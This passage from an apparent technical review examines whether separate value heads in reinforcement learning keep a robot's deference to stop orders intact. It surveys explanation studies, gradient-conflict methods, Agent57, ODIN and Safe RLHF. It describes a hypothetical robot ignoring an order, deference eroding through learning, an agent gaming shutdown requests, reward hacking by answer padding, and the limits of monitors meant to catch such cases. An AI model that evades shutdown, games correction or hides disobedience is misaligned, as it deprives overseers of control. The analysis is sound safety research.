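Participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so random guessing would have been right about a third of the time. No explanation helped participants beat that rate for the Pac-Man agent. Participants who saw bars at random moments did worse than those who watched well-chosen videos without bars. In the motorway task, the bars made participants more accurate but no more confident.

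The Pac-Man study may also overstate how well the reward bars work. Septon and colleagues decided which answers were correct by watching the agents play and looking at their values, so the answer key came partly from the numbers that the bars displayed. They also suggest that the task may have suited reward bars too well. They used heads with local Q-learning, whose values can include rewards that the agent will never collect. But the agent chose its actions by adding up those values, so the bars still showed what determined the choice.

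Their Pac-Man display also showed the bars for only the chosen action, a weakness that matters more for deference. For the robot that ignored the order, such a display would show 8.9 for deference and 0.6 for task, and most people would conclude that the robot was obedient.

### More recent explanations

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) added two critics to agents that had already finished learning. One predicted task reward and the other predicted safety violations, such as hitting an obstacle. An engineer could add a deference critic to a trained robot in the same way. It would predict how much the robot will defer, but it couldn't measure how much the deference drive influences the robot's choices, because the robot wouldn't use the critic to make them.

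The researchers tested the method on 270 people, in nine groups of 30. Lay people who saw only the critics' values correctly answered 69% of questions about agents with a working safeguard, but only 48% about agents without one, which are the agents a supervisor most needs to recognise. People who saw a graph of the agent's whole strategy instead got 60% right for agents without a safeguard, and adding the critics' values to the graph did not improve this. When asked which of two agents was safer, the three groups that saw only the values chose correctly 40%, 77% and 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

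Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man was pursuing. People who saw a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps were right 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Most of that advantage came from an agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. With a video of the agent in a similar situation instead, accuracy was 53.0%. The forecast gave total reward without naming its sources, so bars labelled by source might have helped more. Confidence also did not indicate accuracy, since people using the forecast were right 35.5% of the time when they felt very confident and 56.2% when they felt very unconfident, though the second figure comes from only 16 answers.

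A forecast of both the source and the timing of each reward would explain the robot's puzzling 8.9. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* makes such forecasts for a simulated taxi that can get stuck in traffic or run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast shows the taxi collecting its passenger after four or five steps. With 9 units, it shows the taxi refueling first and collecting the passenger from about step 18. For the robot, such a forecast would show that the deference reward comes from orders later in the day, with hardly any from the present one. Explaining why the robot didn't comply would require a forecast for complying, an action it didn't take. The taxi's forecasts were accurate on average, but for actions the taxi would not have taken, the worst errors in one event's probability averaged 0.78.

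*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also provides a breakdown, without using any value heads. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each component separately. The system then runs the trained policy in a simulator, records the components, and has another language model explain them in plain words. The researchers tried this on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks, and judged the explanations by examining examples. The method needs a good simulator, but because it runs the policy itself, it would reveal a habit that the critic's values don't reflect.

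*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) divides the value of a footballer's action into expected tactical outcomes and a weight for each. As with SAC-D's heads, changing the weights tests how sensitive the existing values are, but doesn't predict how anyone would play under new weights.

### Outweighed, habitual and gamed deference

Difference bars would show that a deference head is accurate but outweighed, if somebody looks at the right moment. HIGHLIGHTS would probably not choose that moment, because its Pac-Man version ranks moments by the gap between the best and second-best actions, and that gap is only 0.3 when the agent ignores the order. A person who did see the bars would be judging two close priorities, the kind of case in which lay readers did worst.

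A program could do this job better by recording every order and flagging each one where the deference head gives complying a higher value than ignoring, but the total is higher for ignoring. It could also raise an alarm earlier, when the margin in favour of complying starts to shrink. This would take little extra computation, since the critic already produces the numbers, but it depends on the deference head staying accurate.

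Such a program would miss disobedience that comes from habit, because the heads may favour stopping while the policy carries on. Engineers would have to compare the critic's preferred action with the robot's actual one. They could also examine how the policy learned. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) does this for a language model by splitting each policy update into the parts due to the reward, to a penalty for drifting from the original model, and to a limit on the size of updates. A similar split by drive might show that deference had stopped contributing to the policy's training long before the robot ignored an order.

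Gaming is harder to detect from the heads. In Hudson's agent, which kept walking back over a tile to trigger shutdown requests, a deference head would correctly predict a large reward for turning back. Its influence would be high, and the reward bars would make the agent look eager to be corrected. A forecast over time might look odd, with deference rewards at regular intervals. Someone watching a video would probably notice the problem sooner, because the agent keeps walking away from its target. Engineers would need a record of how often people had actually wanted to shut the agent down to confirm the gaming, and no value head contains that.

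## Disturbing one drive in an agent with four needs

An alarm that monitors a deference head works only while the head stays accurate, and a problem with another drive might make the head inaccurate. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) ran the closest available test of whether keeping values separate contains this kind of damage. They disturbed one of a simulated agent's four drives and checked whether the agent could still serve the other three.

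### Four resources in four corners

The agent lives on a grid with four resources, which stand for things like food and water. Each resource has its own corner, ten squares from the next, and almost none of it is in the middle, where the agent starts. The agent has an internal level for each resource, which starts at 0.5 and has an ideal value of 5. A level falls by 0.004 at every step and rises by the amount of its resource on the square the agent moves to. The resources never run out, but the other three levels fall if the agent stays in one corner. Each run was a single life of 30,000 steps, so the agent had to learn while its levels were dropping.

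The agent sees the resources in the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, along with its own four levels. Its reward is the reduction in its overall distance from the ideal, as in the homeostatic theory that Yoshida and colleagues describe. With $h_i$ for a level and $h_i^*$ for its ideal,

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} |h_i^* - h_i|^4}, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

One version of the agent was a single Deep Q-Network trained on this combined reward. The other, the modular agent, had four Deep Q-Networks, each trained on a reward calculated from its own level alone. With only one level in the formula, $D$ is the squared distance of that level from its ideal. The modular agent took the move with the largest summed value, as Russell and Zimdars's agents did.

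Dulberg and colleagues gave the merged agent's network wider layers, so that both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable weights. They used a discount factor of 0.5 for both because it worked best for the merged agent, a choice that, if anything, favoured that agent. The modules used local Q-learning, which can make summed values misleading, though a low discount factor reduces the problem.

### Learning without random moves

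Agents of this type usually begin by moving at random and gradually do so less. Dulberg and colleagues varied how long this decline lasted, from 1 step to 10,000, after which only 1% of moves were random. The merged agent needed a long decline to do well, while the modular agent matched or outperformed the best merged agents with a decline of one step.

They suggest that each module learns from exploration driven by the others. When the food module moves the agent into a corner, the water module also learns what is there. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner than the merged agent, which overshot the ideal. A deference module could also learn from trips driven by other modules, but only if somebody gave an order during the trip.

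### One level stuck at 20

At step 15,000, halfway through the run, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20. Neither agent had encountered a value like that. Since the level no longer changed, it brought no further reward or penalty. Over 50 runs of each agent, the modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the merged agent lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

Each module still received all four levels as input, so the strange reading of 20 reached all of them. They may have learned to ignore it. The fourth level doesn't affect the first module's reward, for example, so training probably gives it little weight in that module. The best move depends on which need is most pressing, so a merged network has to use all four levels, and a value of 20 in one of them could upset its predictions for every move.

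The fourth module did depend on the stuck level, and its values still went into the sum. At first, its values were probably higher for actions that kept the agent away from the fourth corner, since the level was far too high, and this would have interfered little with meeting the other needs. After the clamp, the module received no reward whatever the agent did, so further training should have pushed its values toward zero.

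The reward formula offers another explanation, and it has nothing to do with separate networks. Suppose all four levels are 1 away from the ideal, and the agent reduces one of these gaps from 1 to 0.9. Now suppose it makes the same improvement after the clamp, when the fourth level is 15 away:

| Reward for the same improvement | Before the clamp | After the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Merged agent | 0.088 | 0.00076 |
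| Module for that level | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The merged agent's reward shrinks by a factor of about 115, because the stuck level dominates the sum under the square root. Differences that small could easily be smaller than the network's prediction errors. This is an extreme case of the effect by which thirst lowers the reward for food. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, derive the effect for an agent that acts in continuous time, and show that it also weakens the penalty for taking too much. After the clamp, the merged agent therefore gained little by returning to 5 from either side. A merged drive can work well in less extreme conditions. Laurencon and colleagues' simulated agent learned to keep two levels close to their ideals.

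So the two agents differed in their rewards as well as their networks. The modules' rewards don't add up to the merged agent's reward, so the usual argument that summed heads match a merged critic doesn't apply. A fairer comparison would train a single network on the plain sum of the modules' rewards. The stuck level would then add 225 to the distance both before and after every move, and would cancel out. If that agent also lost control, the separate networks would explain the difference between the original two agents, but if it kept control, the explanation would be the square root. The 2022 experiments didn't include such an agent.

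In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*PNAS*, 2023), the same four researchers tested agents with larger numbers of needs and in a wider range of environments, including ones that changed over time. Modular agents coped with the changes and still regulated themselves well as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute this to the exploration that comes from conflicting modules and to more efficient internal representations. Exploration could well have helped after the clamp too, when the merged agent was making only 1% of its moves at random. But neither explanation rules out the effect of the reward formula in the earlier test.

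*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites both studies as support for keeping objectives separate. The clamping test supports this a little less than the citation implies, because merging the drives by simple addition might have avoided much of the damage.

### If one of the needs were deference

Suppose the workshop robot's battery gauge sticks at an absurd reading. If the robot combines its drives with a formula like the one above, its reward for obeying an order shrinks along with all the others. If it calculates a separate reward for each drive, the reward for obeying stays the same. The clamping test supports this advantage fairly directly.

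Containment is less reassuring if the fault affects deference itself. Suppose the microphone that picks up orders fails and the deference signal freezes. Judging by the modular agent's behaviour, the robot would keep tidying competently with no working deference drive, whereas a merged robot might behave so badly that somebody would check it. Containment is good for safety when it protects deference from a failure of the task, but it also keeps the task running when deference fails, which is bad for safety.

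The simulated needs also differ from deference in how they conflict. They compete for the agent's time, but none rewards the agent for forgoing something that would satisfy another, as a deference drive must. Once the agent has eaten, more food brings little reward, so it seeks water instead. A reward for tidying has no such limit, so it can keep outweighing deference. Giving deference an ideal level would be a poor solution, because a robot that had already obeyed enough orders would lose reward by obeying another.

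The agents' discount factor was only 0.5, which shrinks a reward ten steps away to about a thousandth of its size, so they gave little weight to rewards at the next corner. The test therefore can't show whether separate values would preserve an agent's willingness to make a plan that leaves room for correction an hour later. The modules were also complete networks with no shared layers, whereas most value heads share most of their weights. The preprint reports the agents' levels but not the modules' values, so we can't tell whether an observer could have seen the fourth drive become inactive.

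*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a design in which drives oppose each other more directly. Each objective has its own policy, which proposes an action and bids for control of the agent. The highest bidder acts for a fixed number of steps. In one example, a robot delivers food around a cat shelter, where new requests arrive and old ones lapse as cats wander off. When an objective appears or disappears, the designer only has to add or remove a policy. On a grid version of the shelter and two Atari games, the method did much better than single policies trained on all the objectives.

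A policy could learn to overbid to keep other policies from taking control, so Shabadi and Mallik penalize bids. They define a policy's control gain as the value it expects if it wins the auction minus the value it expects if it loses. Under certain conditions, including a large enough lead and a high enough maximum bid, they prove that the policy with the largest control gain wins. This rule is sensible for cats, but not for an order to stop. If the deference policy's control gain is 3 and the tidying policy's is 5, a properly working auction keeps the robot tidying. Giving each drive its own policy doesn't prevent one drive from outweighing another.

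The burden of maintaining separate policies deterred Byrnes. It is smaller here because all the objectives are of the same kind and can use copies of one trained policy, but deference would need its own policy.

### Pressure from learning

Dulberg and colleagues imposed the clamp from outside, while erosion comes from the agent's own learning. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a homeostatic agent that could disturb its own needs. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its three needs grew over time, and it could relieve them by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs at once. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

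The reward didn't favour this outcome. An agent can never collect more relief than the distance it started with, which Metoyer set at 0.75. Calculations on 200 sampled layouts showed that solving the task always earned more reward than that, and the best strategies found with the reset action used it only once or twice. The agents that failed kept their needs low, but their actions remained close to random and they never learned the task. They weren't stuck repeating the reset action either. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

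Metoyer used a single policy and critic, so these results don't show whether separation would have helped, but they do suggest how to test for erosion. Because the task remained the better choice, the failure must have come from the learning process. In an erosion test, the behavior being tested must also remain the better choice. Otherwise, we can't distinguish a drive that fades from one that another drive has rightly outweighed. Metoyer also found that counting resets per episode was misleading, since a random agent would make about 91 in a full-length episode. For deference, the equivalent precaution is to measure the share of orders the agent obeys.

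### A direct test of erosion

Researchers could adapt the four-corner grid by replacing one need with a deference reward. The agent would occasionally receive a signal to leave the resource it was using, and would earn the reward by leaving. The researchers would compare a merged network, a network with separate heads on shared layers, and separate networks. The total reward would be a plain sum, so that all the agents had the same goal, and every head would learn the value of the action with the largest total.

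Each agent would train until it obeyed, say, 95% of signals. The signals would then stop for 100,000 steps while the resources moved to new places, so the other drives would have plenty to learn. The agents' memory of past experience would have to cover fewer steps than this quiet period. In the original runs it held 30,000 steps, the agent's entire life, so the agents could keep rehearsing what they had learned at the start.

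When the signals returned, the researchers would switch learning off, because new deference rewards could otherwise repair the drive before anyone measured the damage. They would record how many signals the agent obeyed and compare the deference head's values for leaving and staying in a set of situations saved before the quiet period.

In the main version, obeying would remain the best choice under the total reward, which a small grid makes it possible to check exactly. Any fall in obedience would then be due to drift in what the agent had learned. In another version, one resource would become so rich that ignoring the signal gave more total reward, and all the agents should then stop obeying, however well their values are separated. A control group would spend the quiet period on an unchanged grid, to show how much obedience the agents lose through lack of practice alone.

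The agent with separate networks would probably stay the most obedient, but it might still lose some obedience. During the quiet period, its deference network would still train on thousands of steps without deference reward, and churn could alter its predictions for signals. The researchers could check this by adding an agent whose deference network stops learning whenever the signals stop. If that agent kept obeying while the one with ordinary separate networks didn't, the deference drive would have weakened through its own training rather than through interference from the other drives.

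## Value heads that share layers in Atari agents, robots and image generators

Dulberg and colleagues gave each drive its own complete network, but most value heads share layers that every reward trains. Researchers working on games, robotics and image generation have found that this sharing can seriously disrupt learning, and that several remedies restore performance. It is much less certain that a deference head would keep predicting deference while the agent learned about other things.

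### A task update that worsens the deference head

Suppose the workshop robot's critic has only two shared weights, $x$ and $y$, both currently equal to 1. The task head's prediction for emptying the cupboard is $2 + 2x + y = 5$, which is 1 below the correct value of 6. The deference head's prediction for stopping when asked is $4 - x + y = 4$, which is also 1 below the correct value of 5.

Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. For the task head that direction is $(2, 1)$, and for the deference head it is $(-1, 1)$. Both updates raise $y$, but the task update raises $x$ and the deference update lowers it. Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -1$. A negative result means the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, which is how *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines a gradient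 conflict.

The remedy in that paper, called PCGrad, removes the part of one update that points against the other. Applied to the task update $g_T$ and the deference update $g_D$, it gives

$$g_T' = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_D}{\lVert g_D \rVert^2}\, g_D = (2, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1) = (1.5,\ 1.5)$$

This new task update raises both weights equally, which leaves the deference prediction where it was. PCGrad normally treats both updates this way before adding them. A designer could also rank deference first and adjust only the task update. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

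| Update | Task prediction (correct: 6) | Deference prediction (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Task only | 5.50 | 3.90 |
| Deference only | 4.90 | 4.20 |
| Plain sum | 5.40 | 4.10 |
| Sum after adjusting both | 5.45 | 4.18 |
| Sum after adjusting task only | 5.35 | 4.20 |

The plain sum does little harm here because the two errors are the same size. If the task error were 4 instead of 1, the task update would be four times as large, and the plain sum would lower the deference prediction to 3.8, whereas ranking deference first would still raise it to 4.2.

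*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad's convergence proof covers only two tasks. It also notes that PCGrad works well in practice only if the order of the projections is random, which suggests that removing the conflicting part "might not be always correct".

A more basic limit for a deference drive is that projection can protect the deference head only when that head has an update of its own. If the head's prediction is already correct at 5.0, its error is zero and it has no update, so a task update can lower the prediction to 4.9 because there is no conflict for projection to remove. The next order in the training data would correct the prediction, but during a month without orders, projection can protect only the head's predictions for situations without orders.

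### Curiosity and score in Atari agents

Some of the best-known agents with two value heads combine a game's score with a curiosity reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, computed curiosity with two extra networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers. The size of its error, which is large on unfamiliar screens, is the agent's curiosity reward.

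The researchers gave the critic two heads so that they could treat the two rewards differently. Curiosity works better if the agent keeps counting future rewards past "game over". Otherwise, dying in a risky jump towards a secret room would count as losing all future curiosity rewards, when the agent would only have to replay the game. If the score also counted past "game over", the agent could pick up an easy reward near the start, die on purpose to restart the game, and repeat. Two heads also let the researchers use a discount factor of 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for curiosity.

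Burda and colleagues expected two heads to help even without these differences, since each head receives its own training signal. They tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart, with both rewards stopping at "game over". A single head did slightly better than two. The full agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without curiosity, but that difference measures the value of curiosity and is little evidence about the heads.

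The heads did help the researchers interpret the agent's behavior. Once it had collected all the points its score head predicted it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Dangerous moments were rare in its past experience, so they probably still earned curiosity reward. A robot that has run out of things to tidy might likewise start doing whatever its other drives reward, and an observer could anticipate this by watching the task head's predictions fall.

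Adding a head can also change how the agent learns. *When should agents explore?* (2021) describes an Atari agent whose curiosity head branches off near the end of the main network. The paper warns against comparing this agent directly with one without that head, because the extra predictions may affect learning. An engineer who adds a deference head only for monitoring should therefore stop the head's updates from reaching the shared layers.

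Agent57, the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, went further and used two complete networks. It replaced an earlier agent called Never Give Up, in which one network learned the values of 32 different mixtures of score and curiosity. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, report that the single network could fail even in simple settings, especially when one reward was much larger, rarer or noisier than the other. They split the value into

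$$Q = Q_{\text{score}} + \beta\, Q_{\text{curiosity}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of curiosity. The two networks have the same structure, learn from the same experience, and both value the next action with the highest total, so in theory their sum matches a merged critic's value. In practice, each network can adapt to the scale and noise of its own reward. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, later described the main purpose as keeping the gradients of the two values from interfering.

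Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared a merged network with separate networks for score and curiosity in an empty room of 15 × 15 squares containing one coin. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the best policy for the score goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for curiosity avoids it and visits every other square. As they increased the strength of curiosity, the merged network had increasing trouble learning to fetch the coin, while the separate networks were far more robust. The conflict arises because the coin ends the episode; otherwise a curious agent could take the coin first and explore afterwards. A shutdown command creates the same kind of conflict with a task reward.

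Removing the separate networks from Agent57 reduced its performance by more than 20% on ten difficult Atari games. Separate networks helped most in Surround, where the player traps an opposing snake and the game then restarts. The Never Give Up agent played Surround about as well as a random policy, but was nearly perfect when given separate networks.

This is good evidence against merging very different rewards in one value. It is weaker evidence against shared layers, because the comparison was between one merged network and two separate networks, and didn't include two heads on shared layers. Some of the improvement may have come from giving each reward its own prediction target, and some from giving each reward its own layers.

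Kapturowski and colleagues then built a successor that passed the human benchmark on all 57 games with 390 million frames of experience instead of 78 billion. It trains a family of policies at once on shared layers. Because policies with large values could dominate the training, the agent divides each policy's errors by their typical size. The same method would stop a large task reward from outweighing a small deference reward. But during a month without orders, the deference head's typical error would shrink towards zero, and dividing by it would magnify noise. The agent avoids this by never dividing by less than 0.01.

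### Rare failures in a simulated ant

Shared layers also caused trouble for the robots at Sony AI. When MacGlashan and colleagues simply gave SAC's critic one head per reward, the agent did significantly worse across eight simulated tasks than the one with a merged critic. This version also took the lower of two estimates separately for each head, which contributed to the problem by making its totals too low.

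Correcting that mistake left one serious problem. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the agent with separate heads learned much less well than the one with a merged critic. The researchers traced this to how rarely episodes ended in failure, even before training. The agent's memory therefore contained few examples of failure, and each one produced a very large error.

This could hurt separate heads more than a merged critic. Suppose one head predicts 60 for forward progress and another predicts −50 for the cost of moving the joints. When the episode ends, there is no future reward, so the correct value for both is zero. The heads' errors are −60 and +50, and their squares add up to 6,100. A merged critic would have predicted their sum, 10, so its squared error is only 100. MacGlashan and colleagues think this cancellation may have protected the merged critic. In a version of Ant that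 never ended early, the gap between the two agents was much smaller.

They fixed the original version with CAGrad, the method from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*. At each step, CAGrad weights the heads' updates to improve the worst-off head as much as possible. In these experiments, it tended to give the least weight to the heads with the largest errors, which kept a few rare failures from disrupting the whole network. CAGrad also caused most of SAC-D's slowdown in training.

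Shutting down a robot is like a failure in Ant, since it happens rarely and ends every reward at once. CAGrad could keep the resulting errors from damaging the other predictions. But if the deference head had the largest error, CAGrad would probably reduce the weight on what the designer most wanted the robot to learn. The effect might be small, since a large error also produces a large update. CAGrad doesn't rank the heads, so it would give deference no more protection than tidying.

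Sharing layers can also help. On the walker's obstacle course, separate heads with CAGrad clearly beat the merged critic. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that learning several predictions may have given the network more useful features, but they leave the question for later work.

### Conflicts in a robot's policy

Resolving conflicts in the critic doesn't resolve them in the policy network, where all the drives share one set of weights. Munn, Tidd and colleagues address conflicts in the policy network in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. They train the critic's heads together without projection and use them to calculate an advantage for each reward, which measures how much better an action turned out for that reward than the critic had predicted. They compute a separate policy update from each advantage and apply the projection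 to these updates before adding them together.

The method divides rewards into two groups, ranking rewards for achieving the task above regularisers, which are penalties that encourage smooth and efficient movement. When a task update conflicts with a regulariser's update, the method changes only the regulariser's update. If the conflicting updates come from the same group, it changes both.

Munn and colleagues compared three versions of their agent with PPO, a standard algorithm that they trained on the merged reward. They used 13 standard robot tasks and two harder families of tasks, in which a humanoid robot had to run or throw while meeting extra goals, such as taking long strides or keeping its hips low. The table gives the average change in reward relative to PPO, as a percentage of the mean of the two scores:

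| Version | Standard tasks | Tasks with extra goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads only | +2.1% | −12.04% | +0.21% |
| Projection without ranking | +4.8% | −17.25% | +1.86% |
| Projection with ranking | +4.6% | +41.2% | +9.5% |

Separate heads alone made almost no difference overall, so splitting the critic is not enough when the policy still adds up all the updates. The 41.2% figure averages a gain of 79.7% for running and only 2.6% for throwing. On the standard tasks, the full method beat PPO in 10 of 13 cases, although one four-legged robot walked significantly worse. Gains were generally larger where more pairs of rewards conflicted (rank correlation 0.74). The extra calculations lengthened training by up to 54%.

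The version without ranking tended to learn the main task and neglect the extra goals. The same could happen to a deference drive, because a robot can become very good at tidying without learning to stop when asked.

The ranking that worked best here would be dangerous for deference if applied carelessly. It puts penalties in the lower group, so a designer who grouped a penalty for disobedience with the penalties for jerky movement would train a policy that puts the task ahead of obedience whenever the two conflict. To avoid this, the designer would need to give deference its own group at the top.

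Even then, PPO learns only from recent experience, so without recent orders the projection would again have no useful deference update to protect. Regular drills, in which somebody orders the robot to stop, would supply that update. They would take some working time, and the robot might learn to treat drills differently from real orders.

### One backbone with several outputs

Separate heads did better than a merged critic in an experiment on image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained such a model with a critic that predicts the finished picture's reward from a partly finished one. The critic starts as a copy of the generator, with small layers added to turn its features into predictions.

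They trained the generator on three rewards at once. One measures how well the picture matches the text, another estimates how much people would like it, and the third checks that it contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. They compared a critic with one head for all three rewards with a critic that had a small head for each, on the same shared layers:

| Reward | One head | Separate heads |
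|---|---|---|
| Match with the text | 0.2804 | 0.2896 |
| Human preference | 0.3138 | 0.3441 |
| Objects and arrangement | 0.4238 | 0.4986 |

The improvements are about 3%, 10% and 18%. Liang and colleagues attribute them to less interference between the rewards and to the fact that each head can learn its own scale. The difference in scale may also explain why Burda and colleagues saw no benefit from a second head, since they had already rescaled the curiosity reward and limited the game's rewards to between −1 and 1.

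The rewards still competed for the generator itself. When Liang and colleagues trained it only on objects and arrangement, it reached 0.6392 on that reward, well above the 0.4986 it reached with all three. (Part of the gap may come from the training data, because in the joint run only a third of the prompts came from that reward's own set.)

Training on that reward alone also taught the generator a shortcut, which was to draw the requested objects correctly but often leave out the background. Adding the human preference reward weakened and delayed this shortcut, but it could still take over with enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. A robot that keeps learning throughout its working life can't stop early. A deference reward with its own head might limit bad habits for a while but eventually fail to prevent them.

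Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, also found that separate heads on shared layers work well, though their heads correspond to different environments, not different rewards. They trained one policy on many versions of the same task, such as the levels of a video game. Suppose the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.9 in an easy level, while in a hard level they are worth 0.2 and 0. A critic that can't tell the levels apart learns an average of about 0.6. Training then encourages the wrong action in the easy level, because it looks 0.3 better than expected, and discourages the right action in the hard level, because it looks 0.4 worse.

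Giving the critic a head for each level solves this. Across 16 video games, it raised the average return on unseen levels by 40.8%. Network size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because on a walking task a merged critic about five times as large still stopped improving early. When two levels were identical, the extra head made no clear difference.

This result doesn't predict how much an agent would gain from separate heads for its drives. A critic that merges levels averages values from different situations, while one that merges drives adds up rewards from the same situation, and the policy needs that sum anyway. In a more relevant test, Liu and colleagues gave each of 100 walking terrains its own value network, with no shared layers, and learning was much slower than with separate heads on shared layers.

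Agent57, by contrast, did better with separate networks. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Each terrain's network could learn only from its own terrain, while both of Agent57's networks learned from all the agent's experience. A deference network would also learn from everything the robot did, but almost none of it would involve an order. Without features that the other drives had helped to train, it might therefore be slow to learn to recognise orders.

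### Testing what the shared layers still contain

Most of these results are scores, rewards or prediction errors from agents that were still training on all their rewards. They show that a critic with several heads can support good performance, but they can't show whether a deference drive has eroded, because a robot that nobody interrupts will score just as well after it has forgotten how to respond to an interruption.

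After a long period without orders, a deference head could fail in two ways that need different repairs. Its predictions might drift while the shared layers still distinguish the word "stop" from other speech, in which case engineers could retrain the head's last layer on a few saved orders. Or the shared layers might lose that distinction because tidying never required it. The head would then receive nearly the same input whether somebody said "stop" or chatted in the background, and no change to its last layer could make it predict the difference.

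Researchers could find out which had happened by freezing the shared layers, training a small new output called a probe to separate orders from other sounds, and comparing its accuracy before and after that period. If the probe stayed accurate while the deference head got worse, only the head would need repair. If the probe got worse too, deference would need layers that the other drives couldn't change. An accurate probe would show only that the shared layers still held the information, so the researchers would also have to check whether the robot stopped.

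Following Agent57, engineers could protect deference in this way with only two networks, one for deference and one for all the other drives. This would roughly double the size of the critic, however many other drives there were. Agent57 also chooses its actions directly from the summed values, so a robot built the same way would have no separate policy network in which the drives could merge.

The engineers could avoid the slow learning that Liu and colleagues saw by training all the heads on shared layers first, then giving the deference head its own frozen copy of those layers. Later training on tidying couldn't change the copy. But if they froze the head too, its predictions would still be based on the robot's old policy.

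## Language models trained on several rewards

Unlike Agent57, a language model usually answers questions without using value estimates. The network that writes the answer is a policy, and the networks that scored its answers during training are normally not used after deployment. Developers can keep the rewards separate during training in several ways, but one network still has to learn from all of them.

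### From comparisons to a policy

Developers usually start with a model that already follows instructions. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, which gives the probability that people prefer one response to another:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

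Here $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a lead of 2 points means a probability of about 88%. The developers then freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the score comes after the last token. With PPO, a value head on the language model often serves as the critic (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

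Unlike an innate drive, a reward model is learned, but it plays the same role because it stays fixed while the policy trains. The heads of a multi-head reward model score finished responses, whereas value heads predict future scores.

### A length head that the designers threw away

Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so a language model can raise its score by padding its answers. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model a quality head and a length head on shared features. One part of the training teaches the sum of their outputs to predict which response people preferred. A second part pushes the length head's output to track the number of tokens and the quality head's output to be uncorrelated with it. A third keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they respond to different directions in the features. *ODIN* then discards the length head and trains the language model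 on the quality head's score alone.

They built this on Vicuna-7B, an open language model, with 22,065 human comparisons:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

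The correlation with length almost vanished, and accuracy fell by one point. The last row is less impressive, because when people preferred the shorter response, the quality head gave it the higher score less than half the time. The head therefore still tended to score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher. A correlation near zero across all responses doesn't rule that out, since different prompts call for different lengths. Still, in a small study, eight student raters preferred the answers of models trained on the quality head to answers of similar length from ordinary models.

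Length was easy to separate because a program can count tokens. The method needs a label for every head but one. A designer who worried that a deference reward also rewarded flattery could give flattery its own head and discard that head, but would first need a way to measure flattery.

### Separate models for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used two complete networks, a reward model and a cost model, instead of two heads. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed more often on these separate questions (69.0% and 66.5%, respectively) than on a single overall ranking (61.7%). The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, while the cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and from labels that taught it to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

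The language model then had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. The method calculates a separate advantage for each and, leaving aside PPO's limit on the size of updates, combines them as

$$A = \frac{A_{\text{help}} - \lambda A_{\text{harm}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. A response that is 2 points more helpful and 1 point more harmful than expected has a combined advantage of 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$, so training encourages it. If $\lambda$ rises to 4, the advantage drops to −0.4 and training discourages it.

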